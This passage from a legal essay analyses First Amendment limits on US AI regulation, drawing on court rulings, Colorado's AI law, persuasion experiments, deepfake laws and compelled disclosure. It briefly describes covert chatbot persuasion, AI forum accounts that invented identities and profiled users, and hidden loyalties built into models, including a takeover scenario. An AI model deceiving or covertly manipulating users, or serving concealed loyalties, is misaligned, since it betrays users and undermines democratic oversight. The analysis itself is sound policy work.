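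Dobson Santiago would limit First Amendment protection to the ideas a system communicates, excluding its functional design. A lawsuit over a companion chatbot released without age checks, for example, concerns the design. He admits that the two often overlap. If a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate, manipulative messages, the defect is in what the chatbot says, so a rule against the design is close to a rule against the messages. His distinction settles cases where design and ideas are easy to separate, but judges would still have to work out cases like this one.

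The scholars' dispute also affects fewer laws than it might seem to. A newspaper that selects and prints an article exercises its own editorial judgment, regardless of who or what drafted it. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The cap on AI-written news would burden the newspaper's speech even if Salib is right about raw output, so the First Amendment comes close to requiring the gap there. His theory would matter most for rules about live conversation with a chatbot, where nobody edits the answer before the user reads it.

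### What courts have decided so far

In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The Court did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online, and the case did not involve AI-written text. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote in a separate opinion that if people decide to remove a certain kind of post and build an algorithm to find it, the First Amendment protects their choice. She asked, but did not answer, whether a human being has still made an expressive choice when a platform's owners simply ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a large language model decides which posts those are.

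A district judge in Florida relied on her remarks in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, had killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a companion chatbot, and his mother sued the company that made it. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the company likened its characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games. Judge Anne Conway replied that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech.

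In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway wrote on May 21, 2025 that she was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech at that stage of the case. Courthouse News reported the ruling more broadly, as saying that language models are not speech. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, and let claims that the chatbot was a defective product proceed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

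Two days before Conway's ruling, Georgia judge Tracie Cason decided *Walters v. OpenAI* without discussing whether output is speech. ChatGPT had falsely named a radio host as an embezzler, and he sued for defamation. Cason ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host could not show negligence or "actual malice", a standard the Supreme Court created to protect speech about public figures.

The 2026 decisions have not resolved the issue either. In August, a federal court in San Jose rejected motions by several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the court for protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. If other courts adopted that distinction, developers would find it harder to compare themselves to editors, though recommending a post differs from writing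 one.

Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools is a more direct test because it depends on what a model produces. The district judge had left the ban in force, but on October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, suspended it while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) describes the order as one sentence long, with no reasons. The order is mild evidence that the judges took xAI's argument seriously, since the challenger's chance of winning is one of the factors in such a decision, but drafters can't learn the judges' reasoning from it.

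| Decision | What it settled about model output | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| *Moody*, majority (2024) | Nothing about AI-written text | All US courts, though the status of the passage on feeds is disputed |
| *Moody*, Barrett's separate opinion (2024) | Nothing; it raised a question about AI moderation | Nobody |
| *Garcia* (2025) | Nothing final; users' rights can count | Only the parties |
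| *Walters* (2025) | Nothing; the judge applied ordinary defamation law | Only the parties |
| San Jose ruling (2026) | Nothing about AI-written text | Only the parties |
| Eighth Circuit order on Minnesota's ban (2026) | Nothing; it gave no reasons | Only the parties, during the appeal |

More rulings are likely. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a federal case in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. The widow disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence there too.

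### Colorado's "reasonable care" law

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, one of the few American AI laws aimed at a diffuse harm. For example, a lending system can disadvantage one group across thousands of decisions without any single refusal revealing it. The law covered "high-risk" systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and education. Developers, and businesses that used their systems, had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. This included discriminatory effects as well as discriminatory treatment, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Businesses using the systems had to assess their impact and run risk management programmes. Developers had to alert the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that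 a system had discriminated or was reasonably likely to have. A violation could cost $20,000, and only the attorney general could sue.

The law had critics in Colorado long before anyone sued. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and Attorney General Phil Weiser called it "really problematic". In 2025 legislators failed to agree on amendments and postponed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

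xAI sued on April 9, 2026. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company argued that developing a model is an "expressive act". On its account, the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) to match the state's views on fairness and race. It cited *Moody* and *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. xAI also argued that the law was vague, that it regulated transactions outside Colorado, and that it violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

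The federal government, which was already campaigning against state AI laws, moved to join the case on April 24. The Justice Department (2026) raised only equal protection objections. It argued that liability for unintentional disparities would push developers to adjust outputs by race and sex, which is itself discrimination. It also opposed an exemption for systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, because it allowed deliberate discrimination.

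Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an agreement between xAI and Weiser, described in McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). xAI would delay its request for an injunction until the state had finished writing rules under the law or its replacement. Weiser would not enforce the law or investigate violations until 14 days after a ruling on that request. Weiser and xAI had asked for the order jointly, and the judge made no finding against the law, although McDermott's headline says that a federal court "blocks" it.

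Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14, five weeks after xAI sued. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments, the risk management programmes and the reports to the attorney general. Businesses must still tell people when an automated system is involved in an important decision about them. If the decision is adverse, the business must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. The attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation before enforcing the law, but this requirement expires after three years.

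EPIC, a privacy group that regretted the amendments to Colorado's AI law, says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that they may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. Gibson's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) listed the case as ongoing on June 1. No court had ruled on any of the constitutional claims.

Nobody knows whether the duty of care would have survived the lawsuit, so its absence is an open gap under the definitions used here. The episode is better evidence of the burden a lawsuit puts on a state, particularly when its own attorney general dislikes the law and its opponent has federal support. Even that evidence is imperfect, because Colorado might have narrowed the law anyway. Polis had convened a working group in the autumn of 2025, and its recommendations shaped the replacement.

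The surviving right to human review is also more relevant to Case B, the ten years of lawful handovers to AI, than the lost duty was, because even an unbiased system can remove people from every decision. But the right applies only after an adverse decision, and EPIC notes that many industries are exempt.

### Rules on outputs and rules on everything around them

A drafter can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing carefully what triggers a rule. A useful test is whether an inspector would need to judge the model's message to know that a company had broken the law. The test is only a guide, because the Supreme Court held in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) that officials' need to read a sign to apply a billboard rule did not by itself make the rule content-based.

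| Rule | What an inspector checks | Likely review |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may not defend an official who refuses to leave office | Which side the model takes | Strict, unless courts adopt a theory like Salib's |
| Developers must protect model weights from theft | Locks, logs and access lists | Lenient |
| Developers need a licence to train above a set amount of computing power | The number of operations | Lenient if it covers all large computing; stricter if it singles out chatbot makers |
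| Developers may not publish the weights of certain models | Whether the weights are public | Probably intermediate |
| Developers must test whether a model obeys hidden instructions | What the model does in the test | Probably lenient or intermediate |
| AI agents may not cut off benefits without a human's approval | Whether a human approved | Lenient |

Of these conduct rules, limits on publishing weights come closest to regulating speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the program did when someone ran it. Model weights resemble that program, though a court might give more protection to weights that people use mainly to produce text.

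A compute licence carries more First Amendment risk than its compute trigger suggests, because challengers would compare it to the old licensing of printers, which the First Amendment was meant to prevent. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let a mayor grant or refuse permits for newspaper racks without clear standards. A compute licence should therefore depend on fixed criteria, such as security measures, so that officials cannot refuse a company because they dislike its model.

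Laws can still restrict what a model says when the same speech would be unlawful coming from a person. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* lists incitement, true threats and obscenity among the outputs that the First Amendment doesn't protect, and Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, adds defamation. None of these categories fits a gradual loss of influence, because nearly everything a model says in the process would be lawful if a person said it.

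### How a training rule becomes a content rule

A legislature worried about Case A, the takeover with loyal AI workers, might write that "no developer may train a model to be loyal to an individual". This looks like a rule about conduct because it regulates training. A challenger following xAI's reasoning would argue that a model's loyalty shows in its answers, and that to change those answers the developer has to remove some training data, reward different responses or rewrite the system prompt. Volokh and colleagues compare these choices to running a newsroom. The challenger would conclude that the state is dictating content through the training process, so strict scrutiny should apply.

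The state's best argument comes from *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), where the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring is not a law about speech just because it may force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". Colorado could have made the same argument, at least for a system that scores mortgage applicants, because the duty in its law depended on what happened to the applicants. The argument would be weaker for a chatbot that discusses race with its users.

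The wording of the loyalty rule matters for the same reason. If "loyal" means the model praises the governor or takes the governor's side in an argument, the rule targets opinions and would probably fail. A safer version would forbid developers to supply a system they know will carry out concealed instructions from someone its operator has not authorised. An inspector might still have to read the system's logs, but would check whose orders it followed, not whether its output favoured the governor. This version would cover secret loyalties insiders might build into a system. It would not cover a governor who openly directs AI workers, so the legislature would need the rules on official use for that.

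A legislature can specify what a benefits agency's chatbot tells applicants, because the government may decide what to say on its own behalf. But it can't use the purchase contract to control what the chatbot's supplier says elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a condition that required American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal money for fighting HIV. A state could buy only politically neutral systems for its offices, but it could not require the supplier to make its public chatbot neutral too.

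The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle in Case B, because part of the lost influence is cultural. A law could still regulate how people become dependent on one source, for instance by requiring AI companies to let users move their chat histories and settings to a competitor. An inspector could check compliance without evaluating what any chatbot says. The rule would make it easier to switch chatbots, but it would do little if the competitors gave much the same answers.

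## Regulating AI persuasion

Both test cases depend partly on persuasion. In Case A, the takeover with loyal AI workers, a governor who has lost an election needs residents to accept the refusal to leave office, or at least to stay at home. AI systems could make the governor's case to millions of them at once, which used to take thousands of willing canvassers. In Case B, the ten years of lawful handovers to AI, voters keep the formal power to reverse course. That power protects them less if the systems that answer their political questions also shape what they want.

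CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported shortly before the November midterms that American campaigns were experimenting with AI text conversations to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them. For fifty years, the Supreme Court has been rejecting the reasoning behind the limits a legislature might consider first, such as capping how much AI persuasion one company or campaign can deploy or making chatbots give each side equal weight.

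### Limits on the loudest voices

After the Watergate scandal, Congress capped both what people could give to federal candidates and what candidates and their supporters could spend. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on gifts, because a large gift may buy a favour from the winner, but struck down the limits on spending. The justices reasoned that because almost every way of reaching a mass audience costs money, a spending cap makes speakers cover fewer issues in less depth and reach fewer people. Preventing corruption did not justify this restriction, since someone who spends independently has made no deal with the candidate. The Court also rejected the government's aim of evening out people's influence over elections, calling the idea of restricting some speakers to raise the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

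For a time the Court made an exception for corporations. In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), it let Michigan restrict corporate election spending because wealth amassed with the legal advantages of a corporation could distort politics. This reasoning closely resembles the argument against letting a few AI companies sway the public. Five justices overruled *Austin* in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) and struck down a federal ban on corporations and unions paying for election messages from their general funds.

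A year later, in *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett*, the same majority struck down an Arizona law that gave publicly funded candidates extra money when a privately funded opponent, or groups supporting that opponent, spent above a set amount. The law did not cap private spending, but the majority held that it burdened the opponent's speech because each dollar the opponent spent above that amount helped a rival. A state that funded a rebuttal each time a company's chatbot argued for one side would meet the same objection.

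All three decisions drew dissents. Justice White would have upheld the *Buckley* spending limits, partly because they kept people from evading the limits on contributions. In *Citizens United*, Justice Stevens wrote that corporations cannot vote or run for office, and that a legislature may guard against the effects of their wealth on elections. Justice Kagan argued in *Bennett* that Arizona had subsidised speech to fight corruption and had not restricted any. Wright, a federal judge, argued in *Politics and the Constitution* against treating campaign money as speech at all. An essay in The New York Review of Books noted that European democracies limit campaign spending and find the American rule baffling.

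Of these objections, Stevens's applies best to AI, since a company that runs a chatbot for 100 million people isn't a citizen either. Wright's applies worst because a chatbot's argument consists of words, so a drafter can't say that limiting it regulates only money.

*Moody v. NetChoice* applied the same reasoning to Texas's attempt to balance social media feeds. In a passage quoted by Techdirt, the majority wrote that government has no business trying to "un-bias" private expression, and that this aim would fail even intermediate scrutiny because it is related to suppressing speech. Courts could therefore accept Salib's theory that model outputs are nobody's speech and so deserve a gentler test, and still strike down a law whose stated purpose was to balance what people hear. Three justices regarded the *Moody* passage as non-binding, but the campaign finance decisions bind lower courts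 regardless.

### What the experiments would prove in court

A legislature could justify a law by arguing that AI persuasion is uniquely dangerous, rather than by appealing to balance, but under strict scrutiny it would need evidence of that danger. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to children because the studies showed only a correlation with aggression, and the effects were small and also found with cartoons. Two experiments from 2026 would probably be the main evidence in a case about AI persuasion.

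*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the tests of political opinion, people rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for bonuses.

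| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

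A state's lawyer would cite these numbers first, then the findings on accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and that listeners could barely tell which ones were inaccurate. They also describe how persuasion could concentrate power even if everyone had equal access to AI, because the companies that supply the models can decide which positions the models will argue for.

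The challenger would reply that AI won by giving people more information, which is what the First Amendment exists to protect. In *Sorrell*, the case about prescription records, the Court said that a state may not quiet speech because the state finds it "too persuasive". AI's effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked people again 5 to 10 months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

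One result suggests a content-neutral rule. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. A legislature could impose the same limits on political chatbots and defend them by comparing them to the limits on sound trucks that the Supreme Court upheld in *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949). But the sound truck limits protected people's quiet, while the chatbot limits would be meant to make chatbots less convincing. They would also work by reducing the quantity of expression, which is the harm the justices found in *Buckley*.

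The other experiment is worse for the state. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The rest also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. (These points aren't comparable with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who used a 0 to 100 scale.)

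A legislature could most easily justify banning covert steering, but it barely worked. Open argument, which worked very well, is ordinary political debate, and users can decline it. As Velez and colleagues note, chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that nobody has found large effects outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology.

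The state could still respond that a one-point shift in opinion could matter in a close contest, that effects over eight weeks may not show what would happen over ten years, and that the covert chatbot argued about one policy while a real one could address hundreds. But these are predictions, and a court applying strict scrutiny would want proof. They would carry more weight under intermediate scrutiny, which the *Turner* majority applied when it deferred to Congress's forecasts about cable television. Case B poses a deeper problem because the drift can happen without persuasion. People may stop forming views on matters that AI handles, and there would be no speaker for the law to regulate.

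A challenger would also point to milder remedies. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which reading a general warning gave people some protection when they then talked to a model that tried to change their minds. If a state can reduce the harm by teaching people about it, a ban is not the least restrictive means.

### Fake videos of candidates

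Drafters have more legal room when they target deception. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. American law draws a similar line, but it protects more deception than most people expect, particularly in politics. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, and no majority accepted that a lie loses First Amendment protection merely because it is false.

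States have tested that line with laws on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted an AI-generated video in which Vice President Kamala Harris appeared to say things she had never said. California Governor Gavin Newsom objected publicly, and in September he signed two laws. AB 2839 barred people from distributing deceptive media about candidates in the 120 days before an election. AB 2655 required large platforms to act against such posts.

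Kohls sued, and Judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839 within weeks. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (E.D. Cal. 2024), he ruled that the law did not use the least restrictive means available. On Eric Goldman's blog, *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law AB 2839 Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship* (2024) quotes him calling the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He struck it down in August 2025. According to the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025), he found that it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. HLLI, the law institute that represents Kohls, adds on its page *Kohls v. Bonta* that he found the law's idea of electoral harm too vague and refused to save any part of the law. The vagueness finding fits the cases on risk and harm, since a distributor would have had to guess how a video might affect an election.

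AB 2655 failed for a different reason. Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) describes AB 2655 as requiring platforms to remove deepfakes that users reported. Congress could have avoided that conflict by amending Section 230, but a state can't. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides filed their main briefs between January and March 2026.

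Minnesota's 2023 law is narrower in some respects. It covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them, made without the depicted person's consent, and spread with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. But a state or local candidate who breaks it forfeits the nomination or office. Kohls sued again, this time with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had voted for the law and had shared the Harris video without a parody label.

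Neither Kohls nor Franson obtained an injunction. In February, the Eighth Circuit's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026) held that Kohls had no standing, because a video labelled as parody isn't a deepfake under the statute, and that Franson had waited too long by taking 16 months to ask for an order. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional. X Corp. has its own suit, but a judge refused it an early victory in December 2025 because it had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025). The law therefore remains in force, though no court has upheld it.

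### Lies about how to vote

A ban on lies about voting procedure looks legally safer. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Minnesota later made it a crime, within 60 days of an election, to spread information that the speaker knows is materially false, with intent to keep someone from voting.

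On August 20, 2026, the Eighth Circuit ordered a lower court to suspend that ban for an advocacy group (*Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*). The group says the state constitution bars felons on supervised release from voting, although a Minnesota statute lets them vote. The court read *Mansky* as allowing such bans only when they pass the usual First Amendment tests. It held that any regulation of false political speech faces strict scrutiny in the circuit. The deepfake law therefore looks vulnerable once someone with standing gets a ruling on its merits.

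Minnesota's ban failed that test on several grounds. It punished a claim that felons can't vote but not a claim that 16-year-olds can. It let private opponents sue and let judges forbid speech in advance. The state could also more easily have told felons under supervision their rights, since it already had contact details for all of them. But the judges rejected the vagueness claim, finding that words such as "impede" and "interfere" have plain meanings.

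That reasoning about easier remedies could help someone drafting an AI law. Officials knew exactly whom the group might mislead, but they would not know which voters a chatbot had given a false polling date in private conversations, so correcting the lie would be much harder. A ban limited to the date, place and method of voting, enforced only by public officials after the fact, would also avoid the dispute over who is eligible. It might survive a court challenge, though no appeals court has upheld such a ban for AI.

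Fraud law requires that the victim believe the lie and act on it to their own detriment. In the same ruling, the Eighth Circuit judges treated this reliance as the reason fraud loses First Amendment protection. A charity scam run by chatbots would meet this requirement, and existing fraud statutes already cover it. The requirement also makes fraud law a poor tool against diffuse harm, because someone has to show that a particular person relied on a particular lie.

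Impersonation rules do not always depend on a victim's loss. Federal law already forbids pretending to be a federal officer, and in *Alvarez* the justices who struck down the law against lying about military medals cited that ban approvingly. Legislatures can extend such bans to AI callers who pose as election officials. Other laws regulate how a message is delivered. In January 2024, robocalls used a fake Joe Biden voice to urge New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant responsible, Steve Kramer, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, so it did not have to punish the message. A jury later acquitted him on state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

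### Telling people who is talking

Disclosure rules add information about a message's source without changing the message. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using an undisclosed bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or a vote. It would probably not cover the conduct examined in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), in which 34 AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments on an online forum over four months. The accounts invented identities and inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their past posts, but they were trying to change people's views in discussions, not to sell anything or influence an election. A legislature could extend the disclosure requirement to such accounts, but they would still be hard to find. A law that made everyone prove they were human would threaten the right to publish political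 leaflets anonymously, which the Supreme Court upheld in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995).

It is doubtful that a bare "this is an AI" notice does any good. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which the label did not change how persuasive the messages were. In conversation, a notice may even make the AI more persuasive. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which all participants debated a language model but some believed it was human. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and the model persuaded them more.

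A notice about a chatbot's purpose works better than a label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them, in one version by showing them its exact instructions, reduced its effect. A drafter should therefore require operators to disclose what they have told their chatbots to argue for. This would demand more of companies than a label does, so it would also be harder to defend under the tests for compelled disclosure.

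Sponsorship disclosure rules have the best precedent. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure of campaign money in *Buckley*, though for independent spenders it limited disclosure to messages that openly urge people to elect or defeat a candidate. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices accepted disclosure for a wider set of election broadcasts. A law requiring campaigns to identify themselves in AI conversations about a candidate would fit these cases, but one covering every paid opinion on public policy would go well beyond them. Some lawyers want courts to narrow disclosure requirements. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *NetChoice and the "Informational Interest"* argues that requiring disclosure to inform voters differs little from the balancing rejected in *Moody*. The eight-justice vote in *Citizens United* makes courts unlikely to accept that argument for now.

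Hidden loyalties are a harder version of the sponsorship problem. A developer might secretly instruct its chatbot to favour one governor while advertising it as neutral. State consumer laws already forbid deceptive advertising, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements. The state would not need to show that the chatbot changed anyone's politics, so the 1-point result would not hurt its case. If the developer made no promise of neutrality, the legislature would have to create a duty to disclose political instructions, and no controlling court has ruled on such a duty.

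### The forced part of the gap

| Rule | Legal position | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Caps or equal-time duties meant to even out influence | Contrary to *Buckley*, *Citizens United*, *Bennett* and *Moody* | Forced |
| Naming the sponsor of AI messages that urge a vote for or against a candidate | Courts have upheld the same duty for other media | Chosen where missing |
| Bans on fraud, impersonating officials and deceptive advertising by AI | Long-established law | Chosen where missing |
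| Bans on candidate deepfakes | One struck down by a trial judge, another undecided | Open |
| Bans on lies about voting procedure | One suspended for a single group | Open |
| Duties to disclose bots or hidden political instructions | No controlling ruling | Open |

The First Amendment binds Congress and every state and city, so it leaves the same gap in what each of them can regulate. A state could not close the gap by amending its own constitution. Stronger evidence would not close it either, because the justices objected to the goal of equalising influence as well as to the proof. Only a federal constitutional amendment or a reversal by the Supreme Court would remove it. The European Union, which bans some manipulative AI, works under different limits.

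American legislatures can still fund more speech without restricting any. *Buckley* also upheld public funding for presidential campaigns, and the *Bennett* majority objected only to tying the amount to an opponent's spending. A state could pay for a nonpartisan service that answers voters' questions, or give every candidate the same grant to spend on AI outreach. But a company could still reach far more people than the state does, and many voters would distrust a government chatbot. They would have some reason to if a governor like the one in Case A controlled it.

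## Requiring companies to disclose structural risks

When legislators cannot ban a practice, they usually require disclosure instead, which lets a company act as it likes if it tells people what it is doing. US frontier AI laws consist largely of disclosure requirements. But a law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech, so courts review it under the First Amendment. How strictly they review it depends on what the company must state. A requirement to report a number from the company's own records is much easier to defend than a requirement to give an opinion about society, and disclosure laws aimed at structural harm tend to require opinions.

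### Three tests for compelled statements

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device, promising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him partly because he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court upheld that part. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws judged under this test survive.

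The test from *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980), a form of intermediate scrutiny, is harder to satisfy. New York had banned an electric utility from running advertisements that encouraged people to use more power, and the Court struck down the ban. It held that a government restricting truthful commercial speech must show that it has a substantial interest, and that the restriction directly advances that interest and goes no further than necessary. The case concerned a ban on speech rather than a duty to speak, and courts disagree about when the test applies to disclosure requirements. If the required statement isn't commercial speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny.

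*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*, narrowed *Zauderer*. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortions. Five justices held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. They noted that California could have publicised its services itself. They also said they were not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

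Lower courts have since had to decide what makes a fact controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) note in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. On that reasoning, a mandatory warning that a product contributes to gradual disempowerment would almost certainly fail *Zauderer*, since researchers disagree about whether gradual disempowerment will happen.

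### Facts and opinions in the Ninth Circuit

The Ninth Circuit has decided most of the recent cases, because they come from California and its neighbours. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), it applied *Zauderer* and upheld a city ordinance requiring phone shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The danger was disputed, but the court found that the notice did not make shops take sides in a heated political controversy. In 2020 a trial judge struck down the ordinance for a different reason, holding that it conflicted with federal policy.

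California fared worse with two reporting laws in 2024. AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement because describing policies in the state's categories would reveal a company's views on controversial political subjects. The court acknowledged that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies may be commercial speech. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirement.

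*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned the children's design law whose ban on "materially detrimental" uses of data the Ninth Circuit later found too vague. The law also required companies, before launching a feature that children were likely to use, to write a report on whether it could expose them to harmful content and how the company would reduce that risk. The court blocked this requirement too, reasoning that it made businesses give opinions about harm and act as censors for the state.

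Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges in these cases tend to be warier of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than of those that only tell users how it works. The phone warning doesn't fit this pattern. A distinction between facts and judgments explains more of the cases.

The Ninth Circuit drew that distinction sharply on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate disclosure laws from 2023. It is the closest thing to a precedent on diffuse harm, because greenhouse gases come from millions of small sources. SB 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue report their emissions. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the opinion's estimate that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies. SB 261 makes companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue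 publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change.

| What companies had to report | Test applied | Result on the request for an injunction |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own sources and from the energy they buy | Intermediate scrutiny | Duty stays in force |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others they don't control | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |
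| Their financial risks from climate change | Strict scrutiny | Probably unconstitutional |

The majority treated a company's own emissions as commercial speech because they were facts about its operations that mattered to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) adds that the court credited studies showing that such reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. The majority considered emissions elsewhere in the supply chain too remote from the company's own business because they involved "diffuse third-party conduct". Companies would have had to collect those figures from others or estimate them from industry averages. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court preferred less burdensome alternatives such as voluntary reporting or estimates by the state.

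The climate-risk reporting requirement failed because it made companies predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and make value judgments about how climate change should affect their strategy. One of the three judges dissented in part. The ruling is preliminary, and the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still review it.

### xAI v. Bonta

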